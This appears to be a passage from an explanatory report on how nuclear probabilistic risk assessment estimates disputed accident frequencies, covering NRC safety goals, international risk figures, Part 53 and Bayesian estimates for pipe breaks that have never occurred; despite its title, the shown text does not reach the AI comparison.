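# How nuclear probabilistic risk assessment handles disputed accident frequencies, and what carries over to AI danger thresholds

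## What is an initiating-event frequency, and why is it disputed?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex installation might suffer a serious accident and how much harm the accident would do. Engineers use it mainly for nuclear power plants, where serious accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their rate by observation. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, reduce it to three questions: which accidents are possible, how probable each one is, and what harm it would cause. To answer them, analysts model a particular plant, list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, and estimate the frequency and outcome of each. WASH-1400, published in 1975, was the first study to do this for whole reactors. Many countries call the method probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Dang,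 Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that its role is growing in all 22 countries that answered their group's latest survey.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, compares the results of these studies with numerical safety goals. It also considers factors such as engineering rules and safety margins, so a PRA never settles a decision alone. But the numbers still influence its decisions, and some of them are estimates for events that no one has ever seen at a reactor.

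Every sequence in a PRA begins with an initiating event, which disturbs normal operation and could lead to an accident. Examples include a pump failure, a storm that cuts the power lines, a pipe break, and an earthquake. Most initiating events lead to nothing worse than a shutdown. The sequences that matter end in core damage, which means the reactor core has lost its cooling water and heated up so much that analysts expect severe damage to the fuel, enough to harm people off the site if the radioactive material escaped. Core damage comes before melting. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first damaged. Core damage alone does not harm the public, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. The worse outcome is a large early release, in which radioactive material leaves the containment before the authorities can protect people nearby.

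The core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year, and the large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number of large early releases per reactor-year. A Level 1 PRA is enough to estimate the CDF. A Level 2 PRA also covers what escapes from the plant, and a Level 3 PRA adds the effects on people and land.

### One pipe break, followed to the end

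A reactor's fuel still produces heat after shutdown, so water has to keep flowing over it. If a pipe in the cooling system breaks, the water drains out, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). Suppose a simplified plant has two defences against this, and the core survives only if both work. An injection system pumps fresh water from a tank into the reactor. Once the tank is empty, a recirculation system collects the spilled water from the bottom of the building and pumps it back into the reactor.

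An event tree branches at each system, with one branch for success and one for failure. All the numbers in this example are invented. The pipe breaks about once in 10,000 reactor-years, a frequency of 0.0001 per reactor-year. Injection fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Recirculation fails on 4 demands in 1,000.

| Branch after the break | Calculation (invented numbers) | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
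|---|---|---|---|
| Injection works, recirculation works | 0.0001 × 0.999 × 0.996 | 0.0000995 | Core safe |
| Injection works, recirculation fails | 0.0001 × 0.999 × 0.004 | 0.0000004 | Core damage |
| Injection fails | 0.0001 × 0.001 | 0.0000001 | Core damage |

The frequencies of the two branches that end in core damage add up to 0.0000005 per reactor-year, or one accident in two million reactor-years. This is the pipe break's contribution to the plant's core-damage frequency (CDF).

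Suppose the analyst was wrong and the pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The break frequency multiplies every branch of the tree, so the accident frequency becomes ten times larger, or one accident in 200,000 reactor-years. An error further along the tree changes the total less. If injection fails ten times as often as the analyst thought, only the bottom branch grows tenfold, and the total grows slightly less than threefold.

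The break frequency is usually also less well supported by evidence than the figures for equipment failure. Plants regularly test their pumps and diesel generators and sometimes need them in real events, so they accumulate data on how often this equipment fails. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), for instance, evaluates the emergency power systems of 93 US reactors from 1998 to 2024. Break frequencies lack comparable test data because nobody breaks a large pipe at a working plant to test it.

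A real PRA adds up thousands or even millions of such sequences, so an error in one of them may have little effect on the total or a large one. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 US reactor units and found a median CDF of about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In a plant with that CDF, the invented pipe break contributes one per cent of the total. A tenfold error in its frequency would raise the total by 9 per cent, which hardly matters. A thousandfold error would make the total eleven times as large, and the pipe break would dominate the plant's risk.

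The multiplication is valid only if each failure probability applies to the conditions the initiating event has created. A pump that fails once in 1,000 ordinary demands may fail much more often after an earthquake that has shaken the pump, its power supply and the pipe all at once. For earthquakes and floods, analysts therefore need to know both how often the event occurs and what it does to the equipment meant to deal with it.

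### What the number means

A frequency here is the average number of times an event occurs per unit of time. The usual unit is the reactor-year, which is one reactor over one year, so a fleet of a hundred reactors accumulates a hundred reactor-years every calendar year. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a plant loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. That averages one loss every twenty years, but the losses will come in clusters with long gaps between them.

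The standard model, a Poisson process, gives the probability of at least one event in T reactor-years as 1 − e^(−λT), where λ is the frequency per reactor-year. When λT is small, this probability is close to λT, so a frequency of 0.01 per reactor-year means about a one in a hundred chance of an event in any one reactor-year. The formula assumes that λ stays constant and that one event does not make the next more or less likely.

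PRA analysts try to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of when events occur. Even someone who knew λ exactly could not say whether a pipe would break next year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, in this case about λ. Analysts express it as a probability distribution over possible values of λ, and often report the 5th and 95th percentiles to show how wide it is. More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is a modelling decision and can be hard to draw. The distinction still helps show what experts disagree about. If one puts a break frequency at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, they may agree entirely about the randomness, but they disagree about λ, and several years without a break will not settle the disagreement.

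### From thousands of events to none

The amount of evidence about frequency varies enormously between types of initiating event. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used the reports that US plants file with the NRC to count events from 1988 to 2022, a period covering about 3,125 years of reactor operation. The most common are ordinary plant trips, which are unplanned shutdowns that leave the cooling systems unharmed. There were 3,007 of these, nearly one per reactor per year, though the rate in recent years has been roughly half that. With so many events recorded, there is little room for dispute about how often plant trips happen.

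Losses of outside power are rarer but still common enough to count. Johnson and Ma found 91, or about one in 34 years of operation. Twelve of them happened in 2003, the year of the large blackout in the north-eastern United States, and none happened in 2005, 2007 or 2008. Treating the events as independent is therefore a simplification even here, because one grid failure can affect several plants at once.

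Counting events starts to become unreliable for small leaks, because so few have occurred. The record includes five "very small" LOCAs, leaks below the size of the smallest standard class of pipe break, in 3,125 years, or one per 625 years. But three of the five happened before 1992, and Johnson and Ma judged the years from 1992 to 2020 a better guide to present conditions. That period has two events in 2,635 years, which gives a frequency of about one per 1,050 years after a conventional statistical adjustment for sparse data. Starting the count four years later lowered the estimate by about 40 per cent.

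When the NRC reviewed the question in 2004, no pipe-break LOCA had ever occurred at a commercial plant, so its frequency could not be estimated by counting. The estimates then in use for a pressurised-water reactor, the more common of the two American types, ranged from one small break in 2,500 years to one large break in 250,000 years, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development*. For the other type, the boiling-water reactor, Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Events* (2007) defines a large LOCA as a break with an area of more than 0.1 square feet, about that of a five-inch pipe. The laboratory, which does much of the NRC's statistical work, took the frequency of that event from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists.

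The frequencies of extreme earthquakes, floods and dam failures are even harder to estimate in one respect. Pipes in different plants are similar enough for analysts to pool their histories, so a hundred reactors yield a hundred reactor-years of evidence every year. Earthquake hazard, however, depends on the site. Thirty quiet years at a plant in Florida are no evidence about a fault in California, and the written history of any one place is much shorter than the 10,000 years expected between the rarest events. Siu and colleagues consider PRA fairly mature as a whole, but less so for some external hazards, including tsunamis. Dang and colleagues find that there is less experience with combinations of hazards than with single ones.

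### Who produces the estimates

The NRC maintains its own risk models of the operating US plants, and Idaho National Laboratory supplies many of the frequencies they use. Plant owners also have PRAs, which they use to support requests for licence changes, among other things. The owners get support from reactor vendors such as Westinghouse and General Electric, the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, and owners' groups, in which companies with similar reactors share the cost of technical work. When the NRC assembled twelve specialists to estimate LOCA frequencies in 2003, it drew on vendors, owners' groups, its own consultants and European regulators to get a range of opinion.

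The nuclear industry and the NRC have different stakes in these estimates, since a lower frequency can justify a looser requirement, but they share much of the same data. According to St. Germain's *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*, Idaho National Laboratory takes its initiating events from the plants' reports to the NRC, and its equipment reliability data from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The industry also influences how the regulator uses the data. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* records that the 2020 update used only the most recent 15 years of data in response to industry comments. Plants had been improving, so older data would have made them look worse than they were. That is a fair argument, though a shorter period also includes fewer rare events.

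### Why experts disagree

Much of the disagreement persists because the operating record is too short to distinguish between very low frequencies. Suppose a fleet has run for 3,000 reactor-years, about the length of the US record since 1988, without a large pipe break. If the true frequency were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of this record would be only 5 per cent, so the record counts heavily against that value. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is 74 per cent, and at 1 in a million it is 99.7 per cent. Experts who hold these last two estimates can both take the record as support, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

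When event counts are not enough to settle a frequency, experts turn to physical models, which give conflicting results. Engineers have two main ways to estimate how often pipes break. One is to count the cracks and leaks that plants have reported and estimate how often such a flaw would grow into a break. The other is probabilistic fracture mechanics, in which a computer simulates how cracks grow through metal under varying loads until the pipe breaks. The NRC found fault with both. Service records are incomplete, and a method that starts from leaks misses pipes that break without leaking first. At the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, for example, corrosion by flowing water led to the sudden rupture of an 18-inch feedwater pipe (outside the reactor's primary cooling system, so not a LOCA). The fracture calculations commonly differed from one another by a factor of 100,000 or more. Analysts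 had seldom checked them against the record of real pipes, and the NRC thought a code should reproduce the first 20 to 30 years of a plant's life before anyone trusts it for 60.

Past accidents may also be a poor guide to future ones, either overstating or understating the danger. After the Fukushima accidents of 2011, several researchers estimated accident rates by dividing the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the total years of reactor operation. Siu and colleagues object that this treats all reactors as "exchangeable", as if they shared one design and never changed. They argue that plants differ greatly and that owners have repaired many of the weaknesses revealed by earlier accidents and PRAs, so by their argument the historical rate overstates the danger.

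Other changes have the opposite effect. Weather caused 16 per cent of losses of outside power at US plants between 1987 and 2008 and 33 per cent between 2009 and 2023, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024). Johnson and Ma find that losses of outside power became rarer overall in the decade to 2022, so the doubled share doesn't necessarily mean that weather caused them twice as often. Still, a national average that includes years when weather caused a smaller share of losses gives little reassurance about a plant on an exposed coast.

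Past failure rates can also mislead because metal ages. Some kinds of corrosion cracking take years to start and then advance quickly, as plant operators learned in the early 1980s, so a long period with few failures can come just before a run of them. Siu and colleagues consider it roughly sound to pool histories at the level of components. That seems right for pumps and valves, which fail often enough to keep the record current, but pooling seems harder to justify for old pipes. When the NRC asked its twelve specialists for break frequencies at 25, 40 and 60 years of operation, the average US plant had been running for about 25 years, so the two later estimates were for ages beyond that average.

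## What numerical limits do nuclear regulators set?

Regulators compare estimated accident frequencies with numbers chosen in advance. The American numbers go back to a policy the NRC adopted in 1986. Before then, the agency relied on pessimistic assumptions in its calculations and on defence in depth, the use of successive barriers so that safety does not depend on any one of them, but it did not calculate how much risk remained. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, traces the change to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, after which two inquiries urged the agency to state its safety aims more clearly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's panel of technical advisers, drafted a first set of trial goals in 1980.

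### A thousandth of everyday risk

The 1986 policy sets two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two "quantitative health objectives" put numbers on these goals. For an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the total risk of death from other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

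Turning these percentages into frequencies requires background death rates. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, a summary of an OECD survey of regulators, give the usual results as 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for cancer death. The background rates behind them follow by division:

| Cause of death | Implied background risk per year | Share allowed | Objective per year |
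|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 in a million |

If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, other accidents would kill about five of them every year at this background rate. A plant exactly at the objective would kill one of them every 200 years on average.

Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, so they do not depend on how many people live nearby. At a risk of 2 in a million per year, a plant would meet the cancer objective with 1,000 people living within ten miles, where it would cause one cancer death in 500 years, or with a million, where it would cause two a year.

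The NRC's commissioners chose the 0.1 per cent by judgement. They thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern, but acknowledged that a somewhat higher share would not necessarily be significant. The distances were also a judgement. Earlier drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. The final policy uses ten miles because most of the exposure would occur within that distance, and averaging over the wider area would have made the objective easier to meet.

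According to an NRC staff paper, the objectives also do not address environmental damage, worker protection and safeguards, among other things. In 1983 the commissioners excluded sabotage because they saw no basis for measuring its risk. They never set a goal for land contamination either, although NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination could harm society. The commissioners considered the question again after Fukushima. In 2013 they decided to improve the agency's cost-benefit guidance, and added that economic damage should not have the same regulatory standing as the protection of health and safety.

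### How core damage came to stand in for deaths

Checking a plant directly against the health objectives requires a Level 3 probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which includes off-site harm. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) thought this impractical as a routine test for individual plants, so the NRC uses two substitutes that don't require estimating off-site harm. These are a core damage frequency (CDF) below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for the cancer objective, and a large early release frequency (LERF) below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for the prompt-death objective.

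Whether a plant that meets the substitute limits also meets the health objectives depends on how deadly an accident would be for the average neighbour. A plant with a LERF of exactly 1 in 100,000 meets the prompt-death objective if such a release would have at most a 5 per cent chance of killing the average person within a mile, since 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005. A plant with a CDF of exactly 1 in 10,000 meets the cancer objective if core damage would give the average person within ten miles at most a 2 per cent chance of fatal cancer. NRC staff chose the LERF figure in 1997, using existing PRA results to find a value that would satisfy the prompt-death objective without being unduly strict.

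The CDF figure is older than the health objective it now represents. In 1980 the ACRS proposed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. A year later the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed the same figure for serious core damage, so that accidents like Three Mile Island would occur only once in several decades. A fleet of 200 reactors, for example, would have one every 50 years on average. The commissioners included the figure in their 1982 and 1983 drafts, left it out of the final policy, and endorsed it in 1990 as a useful benchmark for the staff.

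The LERF figure took longer to set because there was no agreement on which releases to count. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. NRC staff spent several years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop. Two years later the Electric Power Research Institute introduced the narrower category of a large *early* release, which the staff adopted with a frequency ten times higher.

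In January 2001 the NRC's chief administrator asked the commissioners to approve a revised policy that included both substitutes (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). They declined, and the policy has not changed since 1986. The two figures that regulators and plant owners use most often therefore appear only in staff guidance.

### Why the NRC set goals rather than limits

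A US plant can legally have a CDF above 1 in 10,000. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that Congress left undefined. The NRC presumes that a plant meets this standard if it complies with the agency's regulations, which prescribe such things as equipment, testing and safety margins. The safety goals help the NRC judge whether those regulations are strict enough across the fleet.

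The commissioners explained this choice in 1990, after the agency had reviewed a sample of PRAs. The plants in the sample did better than the health objectives required, so the industry might have met a binding limit easily. But the commissioners thought the results were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. In 1987 the ACRS had attributed this uncertainty to variable data, doubts about whether the data applied, an imperfect understanding of the physics, and analyses that would inevitably miss something. The Atomic Industrial Forum had also opposed using PRA as a licensing condition for individual plants.

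The NRC tried out its draft goals for two years before settling on the final policy. Its staff found several past decisions generally consistent with the goals, but that finding depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. In 1986 the ACRS complained that the agency still had no proper guidance on how uncertainty should affect a decision. Under the final policy, the staff are to use mean estimates and examine the uncertainties behind them, which leaves much to judgement.

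The numbers matter more when the NRC wants an existing plant to make an improvement beyond adequate protection. The agency then has to show that the improvement would bring a substantial increase in safety and that this increase justifies the cost. Under its guidelines, a reduction in CDF of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is clearly substantial. A plant at the median CDF that Siu and colleagues found, about 5 in 100,000, cannot achieve that reduction because its entire CDF is smaller. Smaller reductions go through further screening, which takes account of how likely the containment is to fail. In these cases a low estimate of an initiating event's frequency makes it harder for the NRC to justify the improvement, because protecting against a very rare event reduces risk only slightly.

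### How the NRC judges a change to a plant

Plant owners often ask for changes that would slightly increase risk, such as testing equipment less often. The NRC's main guidance on such requests is Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in the late 1990s. The 2018 revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, sets out five principles. The change should comply with existing regulations unless the owner requests an exemption. It should preserve defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk should be small, and the owner should monitor the effects afterwards.

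To decide what counts as small, the NRC looks at both the size of the increase and the plant's existing risk:

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it without asking for the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is considerably too high |
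| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and the total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A request must pass on both measures. The NRC calls the boundaries "indicative", and its staff and managers examine a request more closely as the results approach a boundary.

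The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, let owners drop any measure that adequate protection does not require, if the measure adds little safety or costs too much. It rejected that approach because estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. It wants plants to operate with a prudent margin above the legal minimum, and regards the figures for core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) as an example.

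A hundredfold disagreement about how often an accident starts can move the same request from the most lenient treatment to the strictest, as the invented pipe break from the first section shows. Suppose the plant needs its injection system only after this kind of break, and the owner wants to test the system less often, so that it would fail on 1 demand in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The change adds about 0.009 times the break frequency to the CDF. If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, the increase is 9 in 10 million, and the request falls in the top row of the table. At one break in 1,000 reactor-years, the increase is 9 in a million, and the owner has to show that the plant's total CDF is low enough. At one break in 100 reactor-years, the increase is 9 in 100,000, and the NRC would not normally consider the request.

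The owner must justify the calculation's methods and data, which gives the NRC some protection against a conveniently low frequency. But when the evidence is thin, an owner can carefully justify more than one frequency.

Another safeguard would be to limit how much any single accident may contribute to the total. In 1985 a group of senior NRC staff suggested that no single accident or major issue should account for more than about 10 per cent of a numerical objective, and the ACRS agreed. With a CDF objective of 1 in 10,000, the cap on each contribution would be 1 in 100,000. The invented pipe break contributes 1 in 2 million, so its frequency would have to be twenty times higher to reach the cap. If the plant's total CDF started at 5 in 100,000, that increase would raise it to only about 6 in 100,000. The pipe break would reach its cap well before the total reached the objective. The commissioners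 left the cap out of the 1986 policy and adopted only the two health objectives.

### How other countries set their numbers

Many regulators use numbers close to the American ones, but give them a different legal status. The table shows a selection from the survey by Gordon and colleagues. Figures are frequencies per reactor-year unless otherwise noted.

| Country | Main figures | Status |
|---|---|---|
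| United States | CDF 1 in 10,000; LERF 1 in 100,000 | Objectives |
| Japan | CDF 1 in 10,000; containment failure 1 in 100,000 | Objectives |
| Finland | CDF 1 in 100,000; large release 5 in 10 million | Limits for new plants, objectives for existing ones |
| Hungary | CDF 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Limits |
| Netherlands | CDF 1 in a million | Limit |
| Switzerland | CDF 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The higher figure is a legal limit, the lower an objective |
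| United Kingdom | Risk of death for a person off the site: 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year | Two-level targets |
| Sweden | CDF between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Objectives that plant owners set for themselves |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | No figure from the regulator | – |

The UK's two levels are the Basic Safety Level and the Basic Safety Objective. A new plant should at least meet the Level. If the risk is below the Objective, the regulator will generally not spend resources seeking further improvements. Owners have a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the regulator considers the targets but does not base its decisions on them alone. For an accident that kills 100 people, the Level is 1 in 100,000 per year and the Objective is 1 in 10 million per year. The ACRS proposed a similar arrangement for the United States in 1980, with an upper limit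 and a lower goal, but the NRC adopted single figures rather than pairs.

Countries without a number for total risk may still use numbers for other purposes. Spain assesses plant changes by criteria similar to those in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Some countries are much stricter than the NRC about such changes. Hungary allows no increase in risk, and Switzerland allows an increase in CDF only if it is below 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, a tenth of the increase the NRC treats as very small.

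Similar figures can also cover different things. France's CDF limit of 1 in 100,000 for new plants includes equipment failures, human errors and hazards such as earthquakes, but not malicious acts. France also has an objective of 1 in a million that excludes such hazards. Finland defines a large release by the amount of radioactive caesium that escapes, while Hungary defines it in words. Because most of these figures apply to one reactor, a site with six reactors can have about six times the risk and still meet them. Gordon and colleagues report that Fukushima, where several reactors failed together, has increased interest in goals for whole sites. The British figures for individual and societal risk already apply to the site.

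Several countries set a core damage frequency (CDF) figure of 1 in 100,000 per year for new plants, ten times lower than the figure for existing plants. The lower figure is an objective in most of these countries, including China, South Korea and Romania, but a limit in Hungary. American reactor designers adopted the same target voluntarily. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised them for it in 1990 but declined to make it a requirement.

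The legal status of a number matters most when experts disagree about the estimate. Suppose one expert's pipe-break frequency gives an existing plant a CDF of 5 in 100,000, and another's gives the same plant 5 in 10,000. In Hungary, the plant would be within the limit under the first estimate and violate it under the second, so the regulator would have to settle on an estimate before it could say whether the plant complied. An American regulator could leave the disagreement open, check that the plant followed the regulations, and refuse requests that would add to the risk. This helps when evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. But even if the higher estimate is right, nobody can demand that the plant shut down just because it exceeds the number.

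The British scheme also reduces the problem, because its two levels for individual risk are a factor of 100 apart. Two estimates that differ by a factor of ten will often both fall between the levels, and the regulator would then treat the plant in much the same way whichever was correct. However, estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand cannot both fall between them.

### New American rules in 2026

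CDF makes little sense for reactor designs in which the fuel is already molten. In 2020 the NRC accepted an alternative method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The designer groups possible accidents into families and plots each by its frequency and the radiation dose it would cause at the site boundary. The designer then adds up the risk from all the families and compares the total directly with the health objectives, 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer.

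The NRC has since written Part 53, a complete set of licensing rules for new designs. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the final rule took effect on 29 April 2026. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that it leaves the older licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, in place. The CDF and LERF criteria in Regulatory Guide 1.174 still apply to plants licensed under those older rules.

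Section 53.220, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, sets the central safety test for accidents beyond the standard design cases. The applicant must show that equipment, staff and procedures can deal with such accidents and that the plant has defence in depth, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The analysis must also address "comprehensive risk", meaning the plant's risk as a whole, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the section. The eCFR text allows the applicant to use a PRA, other systematic methods or a combination.

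The NRC is still working out what figures applicants should aim for. In August 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on how to develop measures of total risk and the associated objectives. The comment period closed on 21 September.

Supporters of Part 53 mostly argue that it will save time and money. NRC officials expect it to speed up and simplify licensing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that they hope to complete reviews in 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application. Designers of unusual reactors would also need fewer exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants.

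While the rule was still a proposal, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) supported total-risk measures but warned that they cannot establish adequate protection without other safety limits and licensing requirements. A more basic objection follows from the commissioners' 1990 argument that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, even for reactors with decades of operating experience. New designs have far less experience, so their accident frequencies depend more on models and judgement. Supporters can reply that many new designs are small or have features that make a large release harder, which leaves more room for error, but this reply depends on the quality of the analysis of those features.

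Part 53 belongs to a larger overhaul, which K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations under Executive Order 14300. The NRC has proposed "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to separate the events that a plant's design must withstand from more extreme ones. The ACRS has reviewed this proposal and another that would offer alternative risk-based criteria under Parts 50 and 52. Fixed thresholds would make licensing more predictable. But if a threshold is a frequency, how a rare event is classified will depend on whose estimate the NRC accepts, and the operating record may contain no such events to count.

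## How is a frequency estimated for an event that has never happened?

The simplest estimate of a frequency is the number of events divided by the years of observation. For a pipe break that has never happened, this gives zero, and putting zero into the event tree would remove every accident that starts with the break. Analysts therefore use Bayesian statistics. They start with a probability distribution for the frequency, the prior, and combine it with the record of events to get a new distribution, the posterior. The NRC's reference on the technique is the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood et al., 2003, NUREG/CR-6823).

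### Combining a prior with a count

The usual prior for an event frequency λ is a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values. It has two parameters, a shape α and a rate β, and its mean is α/β. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). Under the Poisson model from the first section, the probability of seeing n events in T reactor-years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

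λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) × λ^n × e^(−λT) = λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ)

Like the prior, the posterior is a gamma distribution, with shape α + n and rate β + T. Its mean is (α + n)/(β + T). The prior acts like an imaginary record of α events in β reactor-years, and updating adds the n real events and T real reactor-years to it.

An analyst who wants the data to speak for themselves needs a prior that adds as little as possible. The common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much the data can be expected to reveal about λ. For a Poisson count over T years the Fisher information is T/λ, so the prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2). That is a gamma distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0, or half an imaginary event in no time at all. The posterior mean is then:

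(n + 0.5)/T

Jeffreys chose the square root so that analysts get consistent answers whether they work with the frequency or with the average time between events.

Adding half an event makes almost no difference when there are thousands of events. It changes the estimated frequency of plant trips, of which there were 3,007, by less than 0.02 per cent. It matters more when there are only two, which is why the first section estimated one very small leak per 1,050 years from two leaks in 2,635 years. When there are no events, the numerator is just the added half.

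### No breaks in 3,362 years

*Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Poloski et al., 1999) covers American experience from 1987 to 1995 and includes estimates of pipe-break frequencies. For pressurised-water reactors, it combines American records with those of similar plants abroad. According to the NRC, the combined records cover 3,362 reactor-years, with several leaks in the main cooling pipes but no breaks. The Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/3,362, or about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

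This estimate is very uncertain. The 5th percentile of the posterior is about 6 in 10 million, and the 95th is almost a thousand times higher, at about 6 in 10,000. The mean also depends on the choice of prior. Like the prior used above, a flat prior contains no information about pipes, but it treats all frequencies as equally likely in advance. It gives (n + 1)/T, which doubles the estimate to 3 in 10,000.

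Analysts who disagree about what counts as an event can also get different estimates. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) describes a leak at a pressurised-water reactor in 1991. The leak averaged about 80 gallons a minute over about 16 hours, below the threshold of 100 for a small loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), but briefly reached about 130. Idaho National Laboratory's database classes it as very small. With that classification, these reactors had no small LOCAs in 1,179 reactor-years of operation from 1988 to 2007, and the mean frequency is 4.2 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the leak counts as a small LOCA, the mean triples to 1.3 in 1,000.

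The estimate also depends on the length of the record. Dropping older years, as Idaho National Laboratory did in its 2020 update, lowers the estimate when failures have become rarer but raises it for an event that has never happened. Halving the record doubles the Jeffreys estimate for such an event, even though the pipes have not changed.

### The gap between the count and the experts

The experts the NRC consulted in 2003 gave much lower figures for the largest pipes. Eide and colleagues report a mean of 2 in 10 million per reactor-year for breaks wider than 14 inches at a pressurised-water reactor. The Jeffreys estimate is more than 700 times higher. The Jeffreys method would give the experts' figure only after 2.5 million reactor-years without a break, or 25,000 years for a fleet of a hundred reactors.

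The record is too short to favour either figure strongly, so the case for the lower one has to come from other evidence. The intermediate estimates help to show where the reduction comes from:

| Estimate for a pressurised-water reactor | Frequency per reactor-year | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No breaks in 3,362 years, Jeffreys prior | 1.5 in 10,000 | – |
| Breaks above about 6 inches, calculated from leaks by Poloski and colleagues | 4 in a million | 37-fold |
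| Breaks above 6 inches, from the experts | 2.4 in a million | 1.6-fold |
| Breaks above 14 inches, from the experts | 2 in 10 million | 12-fold |

The largest reduction comes from the leak calculation, which used the same reactor-years as the first row. The experts' estimates were within a factor of two of that calculation, but they support it less than independent estimates would, because the NRC had briefed the experts on earlier estimates beforehand.

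The last reduction comes from pipe size. Counting cannot distinguish between sizes when none of them has broken, so the Jeffreys estimate is the same for a 6-inch pipe and a 31-inch one. There are physical reasons to expect fewer breaks in large pipes. Their walls are usually thicker, so a crack has further to grow and operators have more time to find it. But how much rarer the breaks are is a matter for models and judgement. (The experts' figures also include failures of components other than pipes, so the gap for pipes alone would be wider still.)

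### Estimating breaks from leaks

Analysts call the cracks and leaks that might have led to a break precursors. To estimate break frequencies from them, Poloski and colleagues multiplied the frequency of leaks by the probability that a leaking pipe would go on to break:

break frequency = leak frequency × probability of a break, given a leak

The second factor comes from a published formula by Beliczey and Schulz, in which the probability falls as the pipe gets wider. The method is attractive because plants have reported leaks, so analysts have to estimate only one of the two factors without direct data.

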